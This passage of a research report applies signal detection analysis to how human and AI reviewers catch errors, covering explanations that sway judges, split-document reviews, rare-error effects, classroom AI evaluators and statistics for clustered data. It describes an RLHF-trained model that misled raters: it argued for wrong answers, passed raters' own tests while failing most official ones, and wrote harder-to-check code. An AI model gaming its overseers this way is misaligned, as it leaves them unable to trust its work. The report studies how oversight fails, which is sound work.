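The content of the explanations may account for much of the difference between the two studies. In the restaurant study, the explanations mostly asserted that somebody had checked a requirement. In the image study, they gave specific reasons why the answer was right. When Cai and colleagues used generic text with no specific reasons, their judges became slightly more willing to reject, as the restaurant overseers had. But the studies also used different tasks and models, and nobody has tried both kinds of text on the same items.

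Without explanations, correct answers were 19 points more likely to be approved than wrong ones. Adding a plain explanation to a wrong answer raised its chance of approval by nearly 13 points. A model trained to win these judges' approval could therefore gain about two thirds as much by explaining a wrong answer as by correcting it. Telling the judges to be cautious, or to solve the problem first, gave only limited protection, and how much varied between models.

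People may respond the same way. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment, yet they judged more AI answers correct when they saw reasoning or explanations. The increase in approvals alone doesn't show whether their sensitivity changed.

### Answers trained to win approval

The best-known study of people judging such work is Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment with RLHF. They trained small language models on two tasks and compared human judgments of the output before and after training. In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own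 tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced the work.

When Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with a task-specific reward model, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. With a reward model based on general human preferences, it rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18 points.

To separate sensitivity from the criterion, we also need the share of correct answers that people rejected, which the published text doesn't give. It can be estimated from the overall error rate. If p is the share of answers that are correct and e is the share of all verdicts that are wrong, then

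$$F = \frac{e - (1-p)(1-H)}{p}.$$

With the general reward model, e rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent after training, while p fell from about 52 to 50 percent. For programs, e rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The initial p was about 35 percent, and the estimates below assume it stayed there because RLHF barely changed correctness.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
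| Questions, before RLHF | 53% | 35% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Questions, after RLHF | 30% | 26% | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Programs, before RLHF | 70% | 34% | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Programs, after RLHF | 52% | 42% | 0.26 | 0.08 |

These figures are rough, partly because the researchers measured misses only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Estimating misses from the reported rise in approval gives somewhat different rates, but d′ still falls to about 0.1 for questions and 0.4 for programs. So people lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and for questions they also became more reluctant to object.

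In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The trained model became good at passing the tests people wrote. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex logic. Raters spent slightly longer on them but made more mistakes.

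A stricter criterion wouldn't fix ratings like these, because raters would reject good programs almost as often as bad ones. More thorough tests would help more. When the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead, approval of wrong answers rose much less.

#### The dispute over the training

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much the experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The model could therefore still learn to sound right, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

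They repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models enough of the text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the text short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, for which the code had also cut short about 30 percent of the problem descriptions.

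Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique, and stands by its claim. The team says that cutting texts short is common in training and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long source.

The critique seriously weakens the study as evidence that standard RLHF produces misleading models. It doesn't change the finding that the human raters approved more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment still shows what can happen when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

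### Documents split among several agents

The way a review is arranged sometimes hides the error. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In one contract, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another sends disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo, though neither clause is wrong by itself.

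Ten model configurations reviewed the documents in two ways. In one, a single agent read the whole document. In the other, five agents each reviewed some of the sections, without knowing about the others, and the system combined their reviews into one report. The false-alarm rate for the combined reports came from reviews of clean versions of the documents.

| Model | Caught alone | Caught when split | False alarms when split | d′ when split | c when split |
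|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9.4% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0% | 0.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% | −0.36 | 1.98 |

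Splitting the document almost certainly lowered sensitivity. Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning would have had to raise false alarms about 63 percent of the time when working alone for its d′ to be as low as it was with the split document. The agents' instructions had named sections that didn't match the documents, but correcting them made little difference. In a repeat with Opus 4.7 on two documents, the catch rate still fell from 87.5 to 15.0 percent.

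Fukui also argues that stronger alignment training shifted the criterion across successive Claude models. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, c fell from 1.86 to 0.96, while catches and false alarms both rose. The trend in false alarms is statistically significant, but its cause is uncertain. The models differ in much more than their alignment training, and the last step changed only whether extended reasoning was on. Fukui also chose the signal detection analysis after seeing the data, and d′ varied as well as c.

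Some of the other values come mainly from the correction for extreme rates. Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B caught no errors and raised no false alarms when the document was split, yet each gets a d′ of −0.17 and a c of 2.65. The d′ is below zero only because there were more chances for a hit (160) than for a false alarm (96). Gemini's d′ of 0.55 is based on three catches.

A developer who used split reviews as a reward would barely discourage contradictions between distant sections, since most of these systems would approve nearly all such contradictions. Asking the agents to object more readily would mostly add false alarms, because no agent can know that two clauses conflict without reading both.

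## Error rates in real work and the cost of each mistake

Many planted-error studies put an error in half of the items, and some put one in every item. Real work can have far fewer. In the Meta test set described earlier, 8.3 percent of the answers were safety violations, and in breast screening only about 0.3 percent of mammograms show cancer. (Some work goes the other way, since nearly every machine-learning paper seems to contain at least a small mistake.)

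If π is the share of items that are flawed, then

$$\text{share of objections that are right} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The table applies this to Rater A, who has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, and Rater B, who has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The counts are for 1,000 programs.

| Flawed programs | A: right objections | A: wrong objections | A: share right | B: right objections | B: wrong objections | B: share right |
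|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 67% | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 10% | 80 | 360 | 18% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 2% | 16 | 392 | 4% | 12 | 98 | 11% |

Neither rater's d′ has changed, but only one in nine of B's objections is right at work, compared with six in seven in the study. For half of B's objections to be right at a bug rate of 2 percent, B's hit rate would have to be 49 times the false-alarm rate. To reach that ratio with the same d′, B would have to object so rarely that B would catch only about 8 percent of the bugs.

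Accuracy is no better a guide. When 2 percent of programs are flawed, a rater who approves every program without reading it is right 98 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for B and 60 percent for A.

### The low-prevalence effect

These figures hold only if raters behave the same way whether errors are common or rare. People generally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes another experiment, in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They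 missed considerably more when the same 20 threats were spread among 1,000 bags than when they were among 40.

Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to come from a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people's criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report larger ones, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

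*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. If Rater B did this with half of the programs flawed, B would catch 78 percent of the bugs. With the same d′ but only 2 percent flawed, B would catch 26 percent. In 1,000 programs, that would mean about 15 misses among 20 bugs and about 15 false alarms among 980 clean programs.

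The effect also appears among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognizing an added case. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

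| | Cancers flagged | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal screening, about 1% with cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The criterion was clearly stricter in the clinic. The d′ calculated from these rates was also lower there, but the clinic data consist of only 100 readings, so that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but they argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses, because radiologists should have tried harder with apparently real patients than in an experiment.

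A stricter criterion may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

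If that is right, giving raters breaks would help more than telling them to be less forgiving. But lapses of attention would normally lower d′ as well, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop across the wider literature. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, and the criterion shift is weaker without it. Mind wandering may therefore have accounted for an unusually large share of the effect in their experiment.

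### Raters who expect planted errors

A rater who knows that half of the programs contain a bug is like a radiologist in the laboratory session, so the study will probably overstate both how many errors the rater would catch in ordinary work and how often the rater would object to sound work. If B's criterion became stricter in real work by 0.44, as the radiologists' did, and d′ stayed the same, B's hit rate would fall from 60 to 43 percent and the false-alarm rate from 10 to 4 percent. If 2 percent of programs were flawed, 17 percent of B's objections would be right, up from 11 percent in the first table, but B would miss more than half of the bugs.

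The shift could go the other way in code review, where reviewers seldom learn straight away whether an approval was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and began to count milder cases as members of a category as it became rarer. Some reviewers might therefore start treating nitpicks as bugs when serious bugs become rare, though this is a guess, since those experiments did not use code.

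A more direct way to estimate real performance is to plant errors at a realistic rate without telling raters which items are part of the test, as Evans and colleagues did. This is slow, because planting 100 errors at a rate of 2 percent requires 5,000 programs.

The evidence that planting errors keeps reviewers alert is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

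AI raters that start each item in a fresh session can't learn from experience that errors are rare, so their criterion shouldn't drift as people's does. A prompt that tells them to look for mistakes can still loosen it. The criterion also won't become stricter when most of the work is sound, so someone has to choose it.

### The best criterion

A rater should object when the expected value of objecting is higher than that of approving. Let V<sub>H</sub> and V<sub>CR</sub> be the values of a hit and a correct rejection, and C<sub>M</sub> and C<sub>FA</sub> the costs of a miss and a false alarm. If p is the probability that this particular program is flawed, the rater should object when

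$$p\,(V_H + C_M) > (1-p)\,(V_{CR} + C_{FA}).$$

The odds that a program is flawed are the odds before reading it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often flawed programs look this suspicious than clean ones do. Rearranging gives the smallest likelihood ratio that justifies an objection, the formula that Peh and colleagues use for tests of checking:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}.$$

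If the suspicion curves are normal and equally wide, the best value of c is ln(β*)/d′.

Suppose a programmer needs 10 minutes to check any objection, right or wrong, and a missed bug takes up 210 minutes later. A correct approval has no further cost or value. Then C<sub>FA</sub> is 10, C<sub>M</sub> is 210, V<sub>CR</sub> is 0, and V<sub>H</sub> is −10 because even a correct objection takes time to check. With 2 percent of programs flawed, β* is 49 × 10/200, or 2.45. For Rater B, whose d′ is 1.53, the best c for this work is 0.58. B's actual c of 0.51 is already close to that.

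If half of the programs were flawed, β* would be 0.05 and B's best c would be −1.95. At that criterion, B would object to nearly every flawed program and 88 percent of the clean ones. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 programs, excluding the raters' time.

| | 50% flawed | 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 450 hours | 82 hours |
| Rater B | 758 hours | 46 hours |
| Approve everything | 1,750 hours | 70 hours |
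| Object to everything | 167 hours | 167 hours |

A company that compared A and B on a test set where half the items were flawed, counting the same hours lost per mistake, would hire A. In real work with 2 percent of items flawed, using A would lose more hours than having no reviewer. This is partly due to A's criterion, and the best criterion would reduce the loss to about 58 hours. The remaining 12-hour gap between A and B comes from B's higher d′.

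The formula also shows why it often makes sense to object less when errors are rare. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, and hits and correct rejections counted for nothing, then with 2 percent of items flawed, B should be so strict that only about 4 percent of the bugs would be caught. The low-prevalence effect does harm when misses are much worse than false alarms, as they are in cancer screening.

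### The price of a more suspicious overseer

Chen and colleagues applied similar reasoning to their restaurant overseers, which became more suspicious when recommendations came with a detailed account of checking. Given 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, overseers without an account would miss 1.4 percent of the 500 flawed ones (7 misses) and reject 39 percent of the 500 correct ones (195 false alarms). With a detailed account, they would make no misses but 300 false alarms. If misses and false alarms count equally, the total rises from 202 to 300.

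The more suspicious setting avoids 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio is rough because the miss rate is based on about four missed errors.

The study's figure of 15 also depends on half of the recommendations being flawed. If only 2 percent were, the detailed account would add 206 false alarms per 1,000 recommendations and prevent about 0.3 misses. A miss would then have to cost roughly 735 times as much as a false alarm for the detailed account to be worthwhile. A developer who applied the figure of 15 to mostly correct work would accept far too many false alarms.

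### Rare failures in classroom AI

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed a monitoring system at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools and receives millions of messages a month from teachers and students. The system has 21 automated evaluators, each a language model that looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a mishandled crisis. The evaluators' flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

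Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined these reports and could not confirm 94 percent of them. If the second model was right, only about one evaluation in 300 had found a real failure. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, false flags far outnumber real failures and are more than analysts can handle. If one response in 300 contained a real failure, an evaluator that caught every failure and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the sound responses would still produce about three false flags for each real one. With more evaluators, more sound responses are flagged. If 21 evaluators each wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound responses, independently of one another, 19 percent of sound responses would receive at least one flag.

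The team made the evaluators stricter in three ways. They rewrote the instructions to require clear and serious failures, chose a judge model separately for each evaluator, and for most evaluators ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run failed the response. On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
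| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The evaluators seem to have become both stricter and better at recognizing failures, since confirmed failures rose while false flags fell by 99 percent. But the improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the team tuned the evaluators on this benchmark and checked the flags more thoroughly after the changes than before.

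The benchmark also doesn't show how many less obvious failures the new system misses. The evaluators caught all 570 cases in a second set, but the team had designed those to be unmistakable. The unanimous rule could miss many subtler ones. If a judge marks a flawed response as a failure in 80 percent of runs and the runs are independent, a panel of five will flag it only 33 percent of the time.

### Seconds of reading against lost findings

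The case for tolerating false alarms is that people can recover from them. A reader may need only a few seconds to dismiss a spurious comment, but if a filter drops a correct finding, nobody knows there was anything to look for. Dismissing 100 spurious comments at 20 seconds each takes about half an hour, which is worth spending to find one serious bug.

A false alarm does less harm when it is easy to check. A reader can dismiss a nitpick in seconds but may need an afternoon to disprove a claimed security hole. False alarms also do more harm when nobody reads them first, as when a system automatically rejects the work or uses the verdict to train a model.

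The other objection is that readers who see many false alarms stop paying attention. Suppose one critic reports 80 of 100 bugs along with many false claims, and a stricter critic reports 60 with few false claims. If developers read 90 percent of the stricter critic's comments, they will see 54 bugs. The first critic does better only if they read more than about two thirds of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues made Codex's reviewer more precise because developers ignore a noisy one, and Rohlfs and colleagues judged wasted attention to be the bigger problem for their analysts. But they also cite research on product warnings that found frequent warnings can make people more vigilant.

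The low-prevalence effect is another reason to expect analysts to miss real failures. Before MagicSchool's changes, only about one in 167 benchmark flags marked a real failure, and an analyst used to dismissing almost every flag might well dismiss a real one. After the changes, nearly half the flags were real, similar to the proportion of targets in a laboratory study that sets it at 50 percent. Nobody tested whether the analysts missed fewer failures as a result.

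The best balance depends on what happens to a flag. Rohlfs and colleagues write that their unanimous rule suits a queue for product decisions but would be wrong for frontline moderation, where a miss could leave a student in danger. They also record responses that only some runs failed, at a lower priority than the main queue. This keeps the main queue short without losing the doubtful findings, provided someone occasionally checks a sample of them.

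## Statistical uncertainty when the same items and raters recur

A small study can give a d′ far from the rater's true value. Suppose Rater A judges only 20 flawed and 20 clean programs, and flags 16 of the flawed ones and 8 of the clean ones. These counts match A's usual hit and false-alarm rates of 0.80 and 0.40, so d′ is 1.09. One more hit and one fewer false alarm would have raised d′ to 1.42.

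If every verdict is independent of the others, the standard error of d′ is approximately

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_f\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_c\,\varphi(z(F))^2}},$$

where n<sub>f</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of flawed and clean items and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table gives 95 percent intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

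| Programs judged | A's d′ (1.09) | B's d′ (1.53) | B's lead (0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flawed, 20 clean | 0.26 to 1.93 | 0.60 to 2.47 | −0.81 to 1.69 |
| 100 flawed, 100 clean | 0.72 to 1.47 | 1.12 to 1.95 | −0.12 to 1.00 |
| 500 flawed, 500 clean | 0.93 to 1.26 | 1.35 to 1.72 | 0.19 to 0.69 |

Even with 100 programs of each kind, B's lead could be due to chance. A study would need about 330 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size. Fewer could be enough if both raters judged the same programs and found the same ones hard. But when verdicts aren't independent, the formula usually underestimates the uncertainty in d′.

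### Twenty-four reviews of eight files

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review systems on eight source files with planted defects. Each system reviewed every file three times. One system made a single pass and named the planted defect in 14 of its 24 reviews. Another added a second pass, in which its models revised their own lists of findings, and named the defect in 22 of 24.

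Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017 as the probability that chance alone would divide the 36 catches at least this unevenly between two sets of 24 reviews. Most journals would accept that as significant. But the test assumes the 24 reviews are independent, and they came from only eight files.

| File | Caught with one pass | Caught with two passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| g02 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
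| g03 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| g04 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| h01 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| h02 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1 |
| h03 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| h04 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| h05 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 22 of 24 | +8 |

A system that misses a defect twice will probably miss it a third time, so the third review adds little information. Across the four systems in the study, 21 of the 32 sets of three reviews were all hits or all misses. If every file had been equally hard for a given system, there would have been about 14 such sets.

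Kwon therefore used a permutation test that keeps each file's reviews together. If the two systems were equally good, each file's difference would be equally likely to favor either one. The test flips the signs of the eight differences in all 256 possible combinations and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 8. The five non-zero differences are all positive, so the total reaches 8 or −8 only when the test flips all five or none of them. Each of those cases covers eight combinations, because flipping the three zeros changes nothing, so the p-value is 16/256, or 0.0625.

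The result has other weaknesses. Kwon made four comparisons between systems, and correcting for that alone raises the p-value from 0.017 to 0.068. The two-pass system caught 20 of its 22 defects in the first pass, using the same prompt as the single-pass system, so the second pass explains only two of the eight extra catches.

### Why more files help more than more repeats

With only five files that differ, 0.0625 is the lowest p value this test can give, so it doesn't show that the systems are equally good. At least six files would have to differ for a result below 0.05. Kwon calculates how many files a study needs for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, assuming the better system never does worse on any file. The study needs 9 files if that system does better on 80 percent of them, 15 if it does better on half, and 25 if it does better on 30 percent.

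Repeats make the result for each file more precise, but they say nothing about how a system would do on other files. If a system reviews k files m times each, and ρ is the correlation between reviews of the same file, the reviews carry about as much information about its catch rate as

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the single-pass system, the table gives a ρ of about 0.53, so its 24 reviews were worth about 12. Reviewing the same eight files 30 times each would raise that only to about 15, while reviewing 24 different files once each would give 24.

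The same thing happens when one document contains several errors, because a rater who skims or misunderstands it may miss them all. It also happens when one rater judges many items, because a strict rater judges them all strictly. With a thousand verdicts from three reviewers, we can learn a lot about those three but still know little about reviewers in general. Statisticians call such data clustered. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data*, a radiology tutorial, covers studies with several observations per patient.

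### Resampling whole documents

One remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the study's own data. With clustered data, researchers draw whole items. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine defects in each of 47 design documents, including three omissions of a decision that the designers had supposedly agreed on. An AI reviewer that also saw the conversation behind the design caught 401 of 423 omissions, compared with 264 for the same model with the document alone. The 423 chances were not independent, because they came from three reviews of the same 141 omissions in 47 documents.

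To bootstrap by document, researchers draw 47 documents at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn document keeps all its defects and reviews. The researchers recalculate the difference between the reviewers and repeat the process, 2,000 times in Farrag's case. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

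Since the documents came from only 31 code repositories, Farrag also resampled whole repositories, which gave an interval of 24 to 39 percentage points for the difference. Treating the 423 chances as independent would have given 27 to 37. Accounting for clustering made the interval about 50% wider but did not change the conclusion.

To bootstrap d′, researchers resample both flawed and clean items, keeping matched pairs together. If two raters judged the same items, each draw should use the same items for both. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap of this kind to test whether further training changed a language model's d′ at recognising AI-written text. The method works poorly with very few items. Eight files, for example, can't represent the full range of difficulty, however often researchers resample them.

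All the judgments in Chen and colleagues' restaurant study came from only 19 tasks, so they resampled whole tasks. Each step up in the detail of the checking account multiplied the odds of rejecting correct work by 1.44, with an interval of 1.30 to 1.69, so the rise in false alarms is well supported. They gave no intervals for their d′ values.

### Pooled and averaged d′

Those d′ values came from verdicts pooled across five models. Pooling can give the wrong answer when raters have different criteria, even with unlimited data. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give an example with two people judging whether arguments are valid. In terms of error detection, it looks like this:

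| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 0.31 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Lenient rater | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

Both raters are on the same ROC curve. The pooled point lies halfway along the straight line between them. The curve bulges above that line, so the pooled point falls on a lower curve.

Pooling can create a false effect. Suppose a critic leads both raters to adopt the same criterion without helping either to recognise errors. The pooled d′ would rise from 0.76 to 1.00, and the critic would seem to have improved their sensitivity. Pooling can also hide a real gain if the critic makes the raters' criteria differ more.

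Pooling items of unequal difficulty causes another distortion. Trippas and colleagues show that if half of the flawed items have a d′ of 3 and half have a d′ of 1, the pooled data look like a single flawed curve that is centred at 1.88 and is 1.32 times as wide as the clean one. Such pooling may produce part of the evidence for unequal widths in other studies.

Averaging each rater's d′ avoids the problem of pooling raters with different criteria, but individual values are unreliable when each rater judges few items. In simulations, Hautus (1997, *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*) found that pooled d′ was less biased than the average when each person had few trials, but more biased when each had many. The number of trials at which this reversed depended on the true d′, the average criterion and how much criteria varied.

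### The probit model

Researchers can avoid choosing between pooling and averaging by fitting one model to all the individual verdicts. Lawrence DeCarlo showed in 1998 that signal detection models can be written as regressions. With equally wide curves, the result is a probit regression:

$$P(\text{object}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x),$$

where x is 1 for a flawed item and 0 for a clean one. For clean items the formula gives F = Φ(β₀), so β₀ is z(F). For flawed items, β₀ + β₁ is z(H). Subtracting leaves β₁ = z(H) − z(F), which is d′. For Rater A, β₀ is −0.25 and β₁ is 1.09.

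When x is 0 for clean items and 1 for flawed ones, the negative of the intercept, −β₀, is the threshold's distance from the centre of the clean curve. *SDT GLM*, a short guide to the method, calls this distance c, but this report measures c from the midpoint between the two curves. Researchers can get the midpoint version by coding x as −½ for clean items and +½ for flawed ones. β₀ is then −c, and β₁ is still d′.

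A study of critique assistance can use the longer model

$$P(\text{object}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 k + \beta_3 xk + u_r + v_r x + w_i),$$

where k is 1 if the rater had a critic's help and 0 otherwise. The last column uses Rater B, with a critic that raises the hit rate from 60 to 80 percent and leaves the false-alarm rate at 10 percent.

| Term | Meaning | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −c without the critic | −0.51 |
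| β₁ | d′ without the critic | 1.53 |
| β₂ | How far the critic lowers c | 0.29 |
| β₃ | How far the critic raises d′ | 0.59 |
| u<sub>r</sub> | How much readier rater r is to object than the average rater | |
| v<sub>r</sub> | How far rater r's d′ is above or below average | |
| w<sub>i</sub> | How suspicious item i looks to everyone | |

With x coded as 0 and 1, β₂ would be zero in this example, because B flags as many clean programs as before. A reader might then conclude that c hadn't changed.

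*Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses the same structure for misspelled words, with dyslexia in place of the critic. The group coefficient tests whether students with dyslexia use a different criterion, and the interaction tests whether they are better or worse at telling misspelled words from correct ones.

The terms u<sub>r</sub>, v<sub>r</sub> and w<sub>i</sub> are random effects, so this is a mixed-effects model. It treats the raters and items as samples from larger populations, so its conclusions can apply to other reviewers and programs. It also pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which gives a rater with no false alarms a finite d′ without the log-linear correction. If the critic helps some raters or items more than others, the model should also include random effects for that variation, or the interval for β₃ will be too narrow.

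A d′ from this model isn't directly comparable with one calculated from raw rates, because the model removes differences between items. If w<sub>i</sub> has a standard deviation of 0.75, a d′ of 1.5 in the model corresponds to about 1.5/√(1 + 0.75²), or 1.2, in the raw rates.

### Radiology's multi-reader studies

Radiology has standard methods for studies in which both readers and cases recur. In a multi-reader multi-case study, the same readers usually interpret the same scans under each condition, such as with and without AI. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design when companies seek approval for imaging products. Readers see the scans in random order, often with at least a month between readings of the same scan so they are less likely to remember it.

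According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many without the disease. Two common methods of analysis, Obuchowski–Rockette and Gallas, give conclusions that apply to other readers and cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* uses Obuchowski–Rockette for AUC and mixed-effects models for the yes/no decisions.

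With R readers and C cases, the variance of the estimated effect of assistance is roughly

$$\frac{V_R}{R} + \frac{V_C}{C} + \frac{V_E}{RC},$$

where V<sub>R</sub> measures how much the effect varies between readers, V<sub>C</sub> how much it varies between cases, and V<sub>E</sub> the remaining noise. Suppose a critic's effect on d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 between reviewers. With five reviewers, the standard error can't fall below 0.5/√5, or 0.22, however many programs they judge. With 20 reviewers the limit is 0.11.

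A company could use the same design to test a critic. If it worried that reviewers would remember the programs, it could have each reviewer judge half of the programs with the critic and the other half without it, and swap the two halves for half of the reviewers.

### When d′ shows no significant change

Studies often report a significant change in c but not in d′, as Benk and Miller did. This does not show that only the criterion moved, because the study may have been too small to detect a change in d′. Suppose a critic raises Rater B's d′ from 1.53 to 2.12. With 20 flawed and 20 clean programs in each condition, and independent verdicts, the chance of finding a significant change in d′ is only about 14 percent. With 100 of each, it is 48 percent.

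The pattern also arises because c is measured more precisely than d′. Its standard error is half as large, since d′ is the difference between two z values and c is half their sum. A study is therefore as likely to detect a change of 0.3 in c as a change of 0.6 in d′.

To show that d′ stayed nearly the same, researchers need an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, they choose the smallest change that would matter, say 0.3. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 0.3 or more and the other a rise of that size. Both tests are significant at the usual 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the change in d′ lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

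Even if B's measured d′ were exactly the same with and without the critic, the study would need about 270 flawed and 270 clean programs in each condition for the interval to fit inside those limits. For an 80 percent chance of the interval fitting when the true change is zero, it would need about 860 of each. Judging the same programs in both conditions could reduce these numbers, while clustering that the design doesn't balance out would raise them.

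The choice of limits matters as much as the equivalence test itself. Farrag set them in advance at 15 percentage points of recall. The reviewer without the conversation caught 88.4 percent of the defects visible in the document itself, and the reviewer with it caught 87.5 percent. The interval for the adjusted difference ran from −2.9 to 4.5 points, which is good evidence that the conversation made little difference to recall on these defects.

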